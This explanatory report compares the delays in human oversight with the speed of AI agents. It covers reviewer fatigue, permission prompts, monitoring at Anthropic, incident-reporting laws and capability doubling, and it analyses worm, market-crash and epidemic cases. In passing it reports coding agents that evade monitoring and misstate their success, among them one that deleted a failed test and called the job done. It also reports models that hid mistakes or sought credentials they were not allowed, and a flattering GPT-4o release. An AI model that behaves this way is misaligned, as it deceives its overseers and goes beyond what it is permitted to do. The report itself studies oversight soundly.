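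The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories, so other firms may see smaller gains in output. Evidence on review elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations and finds that the share of pull requests with a human review was typically about eight percentage points lower when there were signs of AI use. Weighting the results by contributor eliminates this gap. For contributors it calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, or to 40% in repositories active throughout, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review.

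### Approval fatigue

Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents over seven months. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

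In the same repositories, the approval rate for pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient towards everyone. The size of the agents' pull requests hardly changed. Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, because they would expect reviewers with well-founded trust to approve more while inspecting just as closely.

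However, comments mostly record the problems a reviewer finds, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality and that the agents received updates during the study. Their data therefore cannot show how much of the change was due to fatigue.

The median time from when a pull request was opened to its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. In the simple queue above, raising the load from 50% to 86% would have the same effect. Yu and colleagues suggest that growing backlogs may be responsible, though reviewers may also have given routine AI work a lower priority.

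Permission prompts make smaller but much more frequent demands. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, problems with user review contributed to 105 incidents. In 80 cases the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the action would do. Some users switch the prompts off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often people approve harmful requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or haste rather than growing trust.

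More prompts can therefore make a system less safe. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of dangerous actions when shown 20 a day, but only 30% when shown 500. If a filter selects 20 actions that include 80% of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches 72% of all dangerous actions, compared with 30% without the filter. But if the filter finds only 30% of the dangerous actions, the reviewer catches 27%, slightly fewer than without the filter. *Oversight Has a Capacity* demonstrates the same pattern for AI agents and finds that safety is highest when the agent refers only some of its actions to a person.

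Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the harm to reviewing can last longer than one day's fatigue. They apply an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice people have for the moments when they must step in. They also describe a possible feedback loop through training, which in the terms used here is a deviation that would grow by itself. If developers treat approvals by tired users as a sign of success, training can favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes later reviews even less careful.

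Mitchell and colleagues distinguish agents from search engines, which critics might cite as evidence that people will adapt. They argue that a search engine returns pages for users to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Their position paper relies mainly on studies of other automation and AI tools and on developers' own accounts. It does not measure how quickly people who supervise agents lose their skills, or test whether the training loop occurs.

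### Limits on reviewer load

Mitchell and colleagues propose mandatory breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long-running oversight among several people. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotation, and a second check when one person approves many changes in a row. Alongside any target for output, He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly. They also want companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review.

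The queue table above gives a number for such proposals. A reviewer can hold a deviation that doubles every hour only if the load stays just under 80%, so the reviewer must be idle about a fifth of the time. A manager may see that idle time as waste. Fatigue would lower the limit further.

If two reviewers at 90% load take requests from a single queue instead of keeping one each, the average time to complete a request falls from 60 to about 32 minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. This works only if both understand all the work. Skipping reviews also shortens the queue, but some other check then has to catch any faults in the skipped items.

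Another proposal is to let an agent finish a logical unit of work and present it as a batch. The reviewer then makes fewer decisions and can see how the actions fit together, but doesn't see the first action until the last is done. If an agent takes one action a minute and a batch contains 30, a mistake in the first action goes unseen for at least 29 minutes. That does little harm if the actions take effect only after approval, but it adds to the loop delay if they take effect immediately.

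Mitchell and colleagues suggest using canaries to check whether a load limit works. Canaries are known errors that an organisation plants to see whether reviewers catch them. If one item in 50 is a canary, someone who reviews 80 items a day sees about eight in a five-day week. A reviewer whose catch rate has fallen from 90% to 60% would miss about three of them instead of one. It could take several weeks to distinguish such a decline from bad luck. More canaries would reveal it sooner, but would use up some of the attention they are meant to protect.

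## Measured speeds of human correction and of AI systems

Human corrections take anywhere from a fraction of a second to several years. Researchers have timed people for decades, though mostly at tasks other than overseeing AI. Developers have started to publish how long their AI agents run and how many run at once, but they have published very little about how quickly agents go wrong.

### People at the controls

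In the 1960s, the engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues measured some of the fastest human corrections as part of research on how pilots fly aircraft. A person watched a spot drift away from a mark on a screen and moved a stick to bring it back. The disturbance moving the spot was a sum of several sine waves, which looked random, so the person could not learn to anticipate it. The researchers compared the movements of the stick and the spot at each frequency to work out the person's gain and delay.

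They also changed what the stick did. In some runs it set the spot's position, in others its speed or its acceleration. People adapted to each version, so that the person and the controlled system together behaved in nearly the same way every time, at least around the crossover frequency. McRuer's crossover model describes this combined behaviour:

person × controlled system ≈ ω_c · e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

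Here ω_c is the crossover frequency, τ is the person's effective delay and j is the square root of −1. The factor e^(−jωτ) is a pure delay, and dividing by jω means the correction builds up over time. The model is therefore Budd's shower equation with ω_c in place of the gain k.

The effective delay, which covers seeing, deciding and moving, is roughly 0.15 to 0.5 seconds. It is longest when the stick sets the spot's acceleration, because the person then has to judge the spot's trend as well as its position. Plausible values for an easier version of the task are a delay of 0.2 seconds and a crossover frequency of 4 radians per second, so their product, kτ, is 0.8. A person with these values has a phase margin of about 44 degrees and reduces disturbances with periods longer than about two seconds.

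Henry Jex and his colleagues used a similar set-up in 1966 to test people on deviations that grow by themselves. In their critical tracking task, the spot moves away from the mark, and the deviation's growth rate rises slowly until the person loses control. Practised people typically lose control at a growth rate of about 6 per second, when the deviation doubles every 0.12 seconds. If they correct in proportion to the deviation, the limit of 1 on pτ implies an effective delay of about 0.17 seconds, which fits McRuer's range.

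These people were already watching the error and had a hand on the stick. In a partly automated car, the driver may be looking elsewhere when the car signals them to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, found that drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to respond. They responded sooner in urgent situations and later when holding a phone or tablet.

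In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton studied non-urgent requests for drivers to take back control. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, with a median of about 4.6 seconds if they had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds if they were reading. The correction continues after drivers take the wheel, and Natasha Merat and colleagues reported in *Transition to manual* (2014) that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

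A user returning to an AI agent's work has more to catch up on than a driver, because a long record of commands is harder to take in than a road. Developers rarely publish how many seconds users take to answer an agent's request. The best indirect evidence comes from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, studied its own staff. According to BusinessToday's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the study found that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for people, or roughly four minutes for every minute of work.

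Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, describes the same figure as the share of session delays that come from waiting for people. If that description is right, the figure doesn't measure how long the waits are. For finished work, Yu and colleagues report a more reliable figure, a median of 13.5 hours before someone reviewed an agent's pull request.

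A quick answer counts as a correction only if the person recognises the problem. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Unless, cites figures that Anthropic published about its coding agent, Claude Code. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, and human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, compared with 89% for an automated check. The 86.4% of dangerous commands that reviewers missed went ahead regardless of how quickly users responded.

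### Companies, regulators and legislatures

An organisation's delay in correcting a problem usually starts before anyone has noticed it. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that intruders were inside a network for a median of 11 days before being detected. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* gives a mean of 241 days to find and contain a breach. The two figures are hard to compare directly, because IBM's includes containment time and a few very long cases raise a mean much more than a median. A company may notice a faulty AI agent sooner than an intruder, because intruders try to hide.

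Withdrawing a deployed model can be quicker if an older version is ready to replace it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company took about three days in April 2025 to make a first change to an overly flattering version of its GPT-4o model, and about five to restore the previous version. A fault that requires retraining would take longer to correct.

Regulators learn of an incident later than the company does. Three sets of deadlines apply, or soon will:

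- **California:** developers of the most advanced models have 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law has been in force since January 2026.
- **New York:** the RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours, but takes effect only on 1 January 2027.
- **European Union:** the AI Act allows 15 days for most serious incidents involving high-risk systems, ten days after a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

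The EU limits will matter mainly in the future. Lawmakers have delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents "without undue delay", which a voluntary code of practice interprets as two to 15 days.

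All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident or its model's involvement, so the time it takes to find out adds to the delay. If a company took 11 days to notice an incident and used all 15 days to report it, the authorities would hear of it after 26 days and would still have to act. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents blur the division of responsibility between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, which could delay intervention further.

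Incidents with no disclosure deadline can stay private for longer. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months, including models that concealed mistakes or sought credentials they were not authorised to have. OpenAI may have corrected the faults long before disclosing them, but outsiders could not respond to incidents they did not know about.

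Laws take the longest. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force 40 months later, in August 2024. The first duties for high-risk systems will take effect about 80 months after the proposal. California was much faster, with a bill on reporting rules that reached the legislature in January 2025 and was in force as law a year later.

| Correction | Delay | Basis |
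|---|---|---|
| Bringing a drifting spot back to a mark | 0.15 to 0.5 seconds | Fitted to recordings of people's movements (McRuer) |
| Taking over an automated car | 2.7 seconds on average | Meta-analysis of 129 studies |
| Taking over without urgency, while reading | 6.1 seconds (median) | Timed drivers (Eriksson and Stanton) |
| Reviewing an agent's pull request | 13.5 hours (median) | Time stamps on code repositories (Yu and colleagues) |
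| Withdrawing a deployed model | 3 to 5 days | One case, as OpenAI described it |
| Detecting an intruder | 11 days (median) | Investigations of break-ins (Mandiant) |
| Reporting an incident to the authorities | 1 to 15 days after the company knows | Legal limits, not measured times |
| Making a law | 12 months in California, 40 in the EU | Dates of proposal and entry into force; EU dates from Gardhouse and colleagues |

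The rows measure different parts of the loop delay. The driving times start with an alarm, so they exclude the time taken to notice the problem, while Mandiant's figure covers only that time.

### How fast and how long agents run

The most detailed usage figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions. In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

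Most runs therefore end before a person could leave and come back. If a user takes 13.5 hours to review a 45-second run, the delay is over a thousand times as long as the run. Short runs still leave files and messages behind, so harm can continue after the agent stops.

Users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this shift from approving actions in advance to correcting them afterwards as active monitoring rather than neglect.

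Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than its mistakes. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons and found that in 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users wanted to take the next step themselves. If the same mix held for experienced users, they would correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns.

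An agent can also prompt correction by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. These questions shorten the delay because the user does not have to notice a problem first, although the agent may not ask at the right moments.

People increasingly correct plans rather than individual actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 sessions, found that users typically made most decisions about what to do and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* describes a mode in which the user approves a whole plan and can still interrupt while the agent carries it out. The user may not notice a mistake in carrying out a good plan until the end of the run.

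Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out to show both how much the company's agents do and how well it oversees them. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. The company's monitoring analysed over a billion of their decisions that month.

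A billion decisions in a 31-day month is about 370 per second. If they all came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made one about every 80 seconds on average, though an agent may act several times a second during bursts. By August, according to Wilmers and colleagues, agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

People could not review 370 decisions a second, so software does nearly all the checking. Mint reports that an automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds, and blocked about one in 47,000 in August. A separate system scans records of past activity and flags about 100,000 a week for more automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person each week.

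Agents also write faster than people read. Language models produce text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and commercial services often deliver 50 to 200 tokens a second. At 60 tokens a second, a model writes 2,700 words a minute. Marc Brysbaert estimates in *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019) that adults read silently at 238 words a minute, about one eleventh of that speed. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

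### Doublings within a legislative cycle

Legislatures respond more to changes in what AI systems can do than to single actions. A common measure of those changes is the task horizon, defined by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR hired programmers and timed them, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. One task, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies, took them about eight hours.

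Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the horizon's doubling time at about four months. It also cites METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the stricter 80% horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found a doubling time of 89 days (about three months) since 2024. From 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was about seven months.

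The table shows how many doublings would occur during several political processes if the doubling time were four months, and how much less growth there would be if it were seven months.

| Process | Length | Doublings at 4 months | Growth at 4 months | Growth at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's law, from introduction to force | 12 months | 3 | 8-fold | 3-fold |
| The time between US House elections | 24 months | 6 | 64-fold | 11-fold |
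| EU AI Act, from proposal to force | 40 months | 10 | 1,000-fold | 50-fold |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to the first high-risk duties | 80 months | 20 | 1,000,000-fold | 2,800-fold |

The lower rows are calculations, not forecasts. Ten doublings from 16 hours would give over 16,000 hours, or about eight working years, and nobody has tasks that could test this. A small error in the doubling time would also change the result greatly over 40 months. Over California's 12 months, the results from the two rates differ by a factor of less than three.

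A more recent report by METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing even faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi gives METR's comparison as roughly double the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times that rate. Anthropic redacted much of the report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the findings harder to check.

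Faster growth in AI capabilities doesn't shorten every political process. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's remark that even a self-improving AI system could not make elections happen before the dates a constitution sets.

A model that can complete longer tasks may do exactly what people want, so growth in capability is not itself a deviation. A model's horizon is also not the length of time it can safely work alone. Zhu and Cai point out that a 50% success rate is too low for many uses, and that the measure is based on how long people take to complete comparatively clean tasks.

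For a legislature, the deviation is closer to the gap between dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them. Suppose abilities double every four months and safeguards, measured on a comparable scale, double every five. The ratio of abilities to safeguards then doubles every 20 months, because 1/4 − 1/5 = 1/20. Over the 40 months of the EU AI Act, that ratio would double twice, while abilities alone would double ten times. If safeguards improved as fast as abilities, the ratio would stay constant.

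No comparable measure of safeguards exists. Mint reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. That figure measures effort, and safeguards could still keep up on a small share if improving them takes little computing power.

### Three delay ratios

The table shows how many decisions or doublings fit within the human delay for a user, a company and a legislature. Each number is that delay divided by a time scale of the AI system.

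| Pairing | Delay | AI time scale | Ratio | Measured | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user watching one agent | 1 minute | One decision every 80 seconds | 0.75 decisions | Anthropic's totals of agents and decisions | The minute to read, understand and interrupt; that the totals cover the same agents |
| A company and its agents | 11 days | One decision every 80 seconds | 12,000 decisions per agent | The same totals, and Mandiant's median | That a faulty agent goes unnoticed as long as an intruder |
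| The EU and AI capability | 40 months | Doubling every 4 months | 10 doublings | The dates of the AI Act, and the recent doubling time | That the next law takes as long and the trend continues |

A user who is already watching can usually keep up with a single agent at this average pace. Even if the user took six seconds to respond, like a driver who had been reading before taking over, the ratio of response time to the time between decisions would be below 0.1. The user would lose this advantage when watching many agents, because 30 of them would make about 22 decisions a minute in total.

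The company's ratio looks alarming, but most of those 12,000 decisions are presumably harmless. What matters is whether a mistake grows and how many decisions it takes to double. The effect of some assumed values is as follows:

| If a mistake doubles every | Doublings in 1 minute | pτ for the user | Doublings in 11 days | pτ for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 decisions | 0.075 | 0.05 | 1,200 | 820 |
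| 1,000 decisions | 0.00075 | 0.0005 | 12 | 8.2 |
| 10,000 decisions | 0.000075 | 0.00005 | 1.2 | 0.82 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under Åström's rule, which calls for a pτ of at most 0.33, the user could control any of these deviations. The company could not robustly control even one that doubles every 10,000 decisions, although that deviation's pτ would be below 1, the limit for a proportional correction. If the deviation never grows, the company can still remove it after 11 days.

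If the deviation grows as fast as the task horizon, the legislature's ten doublings correspond to a pτ of 6.9, far above the limit of 2 for linear time-invariant controllers. If the ratio of abilities to safeguards doubles every 20 months instead, pτ would be 1.4, which is within the theoretical limit but too high for a simple proportional correction. At that rate, California's 12 months would give 0.42, close to Åström's rule. Whether the legislature appears far too slow or nearly fast enough therefore depends on a growth rate that nobody has measured.

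### The missing growth rate

How fast an AI system's behaviour departs from what people want depends not only on its actions per second but also on what fraction of those actions are wrong, how much harm each wrong action does, and whether one mistake leads to others. An agent that makes ten edits a second does not deviate if every edit is correct, while an agent that acts once a day could publish a password. A deviation can grow by itself only if one mistake leads to others.

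The nearest thing to a measured rate comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), in which the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions. It found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of sessions and of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported the conversion as complete.

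These rates are per session, not per hour, and they don't give a doubling time. Two per cent of 8,600 sessions is about 170 sessions for each behaviour. In some of these, the damage may have ended with the session. In others, later work may have relied on a false report. The correction loop could treat the isolated cases as sudden jumps, but it would need to detect the others before the damage spread.

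Anthropic's count of blocked actions, one per 47,000 decisions or more than 21,000 in August, probably includes some harmless actions that the monitor stopped by mistake, and it excludes any dangerous ones the monitor missed. If every block was justified and the monitor caught 89% of dangerous actions, the rate Unless gives for the automated check in Claude Code, then about 2,600 dangerous actions would have gone ahead that month. Neither assumption has evidence behind it, and raising the catch rate to 99% would lower the estimate to about 215.

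For actions that nobody can reverse, frequency matters more than growth rate. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent making one decision every 80 seconds would take an irreversible action about every three hours. Most of these would be what the user wanted, but for the rest, a correction even one second later would be too late.

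*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing data may not show whether people can oversee AI research as it speeds up, and proposes measures to track this. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants to measure how long agent activity waits for review. That measurement would give part of the loop delay τ, but not the growth rate p.

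Finding the growth rate requires at least two measurements of the same deviation before anyone corrects it. If its size is x₁ at time t₁ and x₂ at time t₂, then

p = ln(x₂/x₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

For example, if an agent's error had reached 20 files by noon and 80 by two o'clock, p would be 0.69 per hour and the doubling time one hour. Investigators could often reconstruct both numbers from time-stamped logs. They would need to include errors that stopped growing, because studying only the worst incidents would make deviations seem faster than they usually are.

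## Cases in which a process outran its correctors

For a few failures in computer networks, financial markets, public health and AI laboratories, investigators have reconstructed both how fast the deviation grew and when people responded to it. In several of these cases, someone had a warning, or even a remedy, well before the damage, so the deviation was not always too fast for people to correct.

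### The Slammer worm

Slammer, also called Sapphire, was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another without human help. It began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected computers doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines, and it infected at least 75,000 in all.

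At that rate, the worm would spread from one computer to 75,000 in 16.2 doublings, or about two minutes and twenty seconds. It took longer in practice because its own traffic filled the network links. Growth slowed after about three minutes, by which time infected machines were sending 55 million probes a second.

Many network operators began to block Slammer's traffic within an hour, which is quick by human standards but more than 400 times as long as the worm's doubling time. Moore and colleagues found that even the earliest blocks did nothing to limit the worm's spread, because they came long after it had infected almost every vulnerable machine.

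The blocks still helped, because infected machines were congesting the networks around them. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same six researchers, lists failures of cash machines and of data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre near Seattle. Blocking also caused little disruption, since few essential services needed the network port the worm used. The researchers point out that if the worm had used the port for ordinary web traffic, the blocks could have done more harm than the worm.

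Patching, a much slower correction, would have prevented the outbreak. A security researcher had found the flaw by July 2002, and Microsoft released a patch that summer, which gave administrators six months to install it. The patch could not help a machine that was already sending out copies, but it protected any machine that already had it, however fast the worm spread.

### Reaction times for stopping a worm

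Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), calculated how quickly a defence must react to contain a worm. Their reaction time covers detecting the worm, telling every defender about it and starting to block it, so it corresponds to the loop delay τ. Suppose each infected computer sends r probes a second to random addresses, and N of the 2³² possible addresses belong to vulnerable machines. While most of these are still uninfected, each infected computer infects others at the rate

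β = r · N / 2³²

Early in its spread, the Slammer worm sent about 4,000 probes a second from each infected machine. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, each infected machine would infect 0.07 others per second, which gives a doubling time of about 10 seconds, close to the measured 8.5 seconds.

The researchers simulated a worm modelled on Code Red, which spread in 2001. In their model, 360,000 machines were vulnerable and each infected machine sent 10 probes a second, which gives a doubling time of about 14 minutes. They then tried faster versions. They compared blocking all traffic from the addresses of infected machines with blocking any traffic that contains the worm's code. The table shows the slowest reaction that still contained the worm in 95% of simulated outbreaks.

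| Probes per second | Share of machines infected after 24 hours | Blocking infected addresses | Blocking the worm's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | At most 1% | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 100 | At most 10% | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |

At 1,000 probes a second, even the second defence has to react within about two minutes.

The first defence blocks infected machines one at a time. Each machine keeps infecting others until the defenders block it, so the worm dies out only if a machine infects fewer than one other on average in that time, which means β times the reaction time must be below 1. For the slowest worm, 1/β is 20 minutes, exactly the threshold in the simulations. A growth-delay product of 1 was also the limit for a correction proportional to the old deviation, because both corrections remove only what was there one delay ago.

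The second defence stops all further spread immediately, so it can start as late as the moment the infection reaches 1% of the machines, or 3,600. An average worm takes about 12 doublings, or 2 hours and 40 minutes, to infect that many. The limit in the table is shorter because some worms find several victims early by luck.

Slammer had fewer targets than the simulated worms but sent probes faster. With 360,000 targets, a worm sending about 830 probes a second would spread as fast as Slammer did. Defenders would therefore have needed to block Slammer's code everywhere within roughly two minutes, but they took up to an hour. *Internet Quarantine* and the two Slammer papers all conclude that defences against fast worms must be automatic.

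The times in the table assume that every machine on the internet takes part in the defence. When only the 100 largest network operators took part, covering 99.7% of the paths between networks, a worm sending 100 probes a second still infected at least 18% of the vulnerable machines, however fast the operators reacted. A very fast response with small gaps in coverage can therefore do worse than a slower one with complete coverage.

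The simulated worm also grew faster than the real Code Red, which doubled about every 37 minutes. Administrators would have had more than five hours to block the real worm's code. But Moore and colleagues judged from records of the outbreak that administrators could not routinely intervene within 24 hours, and most infected machines went unpatched for 16 days.

### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The main indices, already down that day, fell by a further 5 to 6% before they rebounded, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

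At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to the passages of the report that Mother Jones (2010) reproduces, the program had sold about 35,000 of them by 2:45, for roughly $1.9 billion. Over those 13 minutes, longer-term investors as a group sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought. The program set its pace by recent trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster as volume rose.

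Other fast traders did not absorb the fall. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined records of every E-Mini transaction that day and on the three days before. It found that high-frequency traders, who buy and sell within seconds, traded in the same way during the fall as at other times. They were fast enough to correct the price but were not trying to do so.

According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the E-Mini's price fell by about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then began to rise.

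The exchange's software triggered the pause without anyone having to notice the fall. The CFTC explains that many investors leave standing orders to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The software checks whether the orders already in the system could cause such a cascade and move the price by more than a set amount, and if so it pauses trading. It can therefore act before such a fall happens, while a person watching the price could react only afterwards.

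*"Flash Crash" on May 6, 2010* (2011) explains that the five-second pause was long enough because traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during it. New buyers could place orders before any more sales went through. A drawback was that futures prices could not guide share prices during the pause.

The timing strongly suggests that the pause helped. It came at the E-Mini's lowest price of the day, and according to slides by the SEC and CFTC (2010), the rebound began then. But low prices might have attracted buyers without a pause, and a single event can't rule that out. The pause also left the original cause in place. FOW reports that the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, when the market was already rising. A separate shortage of buyers for individual shares was only beginning at 2:45, so the pause in the E-Mini did not protect those shares.

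### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US brokerage, had 45 minutes to respond to a much simpler fault and still lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the events in detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers because a technician missed one. The eighth server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It had once counted the shares already traded and stopped when the order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the code. When the market opened on 1 August, the new orders activated the old code, which sent small orders without stopping.

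Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at nearly 1,500 trades a second. The firm ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

These positions grew by steady drift, because one mistaken trade did not cause the next. For steady drift, the longest tolerable delay is the tolerance M divided by the rate of drift v. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that received many of the unexplained trades. If all $6.65 billion had built up in that account at an even pace, the account would have passed the limit in less than a second. No automatic control enforced the limit, and the staff's monitoring screen did not display it.

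From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent 97 automated e-mails that identified the old code as the source of an error. The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to prevent the losses. Nobody acted on the e-mails, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them.

Once the market opened, senior staff saw the positions growing but could not tell why. The account mixed trades from several sources, and the monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the system kept trading.

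The technicians suspected the new software and then made the problem worse by removing it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. New orders began to activate the old code left on those servers too. If orders were spread evenly, up to eight times as many could now trigger the fault. Because the technicians had misunderstood the cause, reacting faster would only have meant making the mistake sooner.

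Disconnecting the system would have worked whatever the cause. At the average rate of about $10 million a minute, disconnecting it after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million. This estimate is rough because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares.

Knight had also had ten months to learn from an earlier mistake. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault but did not review its other systems for similar risks, though it had ample time to do so. The SEC criticises this narrow response.

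### COVID-19 and delayed test reports

In 2020, health authorities could see the growth in COVID-19 infections only after a long delay. An infected person usually takes several days to develop symptoms, and more days pass before a positive test enters the statistics. *Can the COVID-19 Epidemic Be Controlled on the Basis of Daily Test Reports?* (Casella, 2020) analysed this loop with linear control theory and checked the model against data from several outbreaks.

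He compared two strategies. Under mitigation, an authority lets the epidemic continue but adjusts restrictions to keep infections at a manageable level. Under suppression, it imposes measures strong enough to make infections fall. He found that mitigation can fail because delay, unstable growth and uncertainty combine, but suppression can work if the measures are strong enough and begin early.

Suppose that without restrictions infections double every three days, and that test reports describe infections from ten days ago. The growth-delay product is then 2.3, above the limit of 2 for linear time-invariant controllers. Infections grow tenfold within the delay, so when the reports show 100 new infections a day, the actual number is about 1,000. An authority trying to hold infections steady by tightening and loosening the rules would always be responding to a much earlier stage of the epidemic.

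If the authority imposes a lockdown that halves new infections every week, they fall from 1,000 a day to 100 in a little over three weeks, even though the delay is still ten days. If people follow the rules less closely and infections halve only every two weeks, the fall takes about seven weeks. The authority can manage without an accurate forecast if its measures are strong enough to leave a wide margin for error.

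This is consistent with the limits on the growth-delay product, which apply to holding a deviation steady while it still tends to grow. A lockdown removes that tendency, so a product calculated for the unrestricted epidemic no longer applies. The product of 2.3 therefore did not mean that health authorities were powerless.

The delay still made the outbreak larger. In this example, waiting one more week before the lockdown would multiply the peak by five. Reported infections would also keep rising for ten days after the lockdown began, from 100 to 1,000 a day. An authority that mistook this rise for failure might add restrictions it didn't need.

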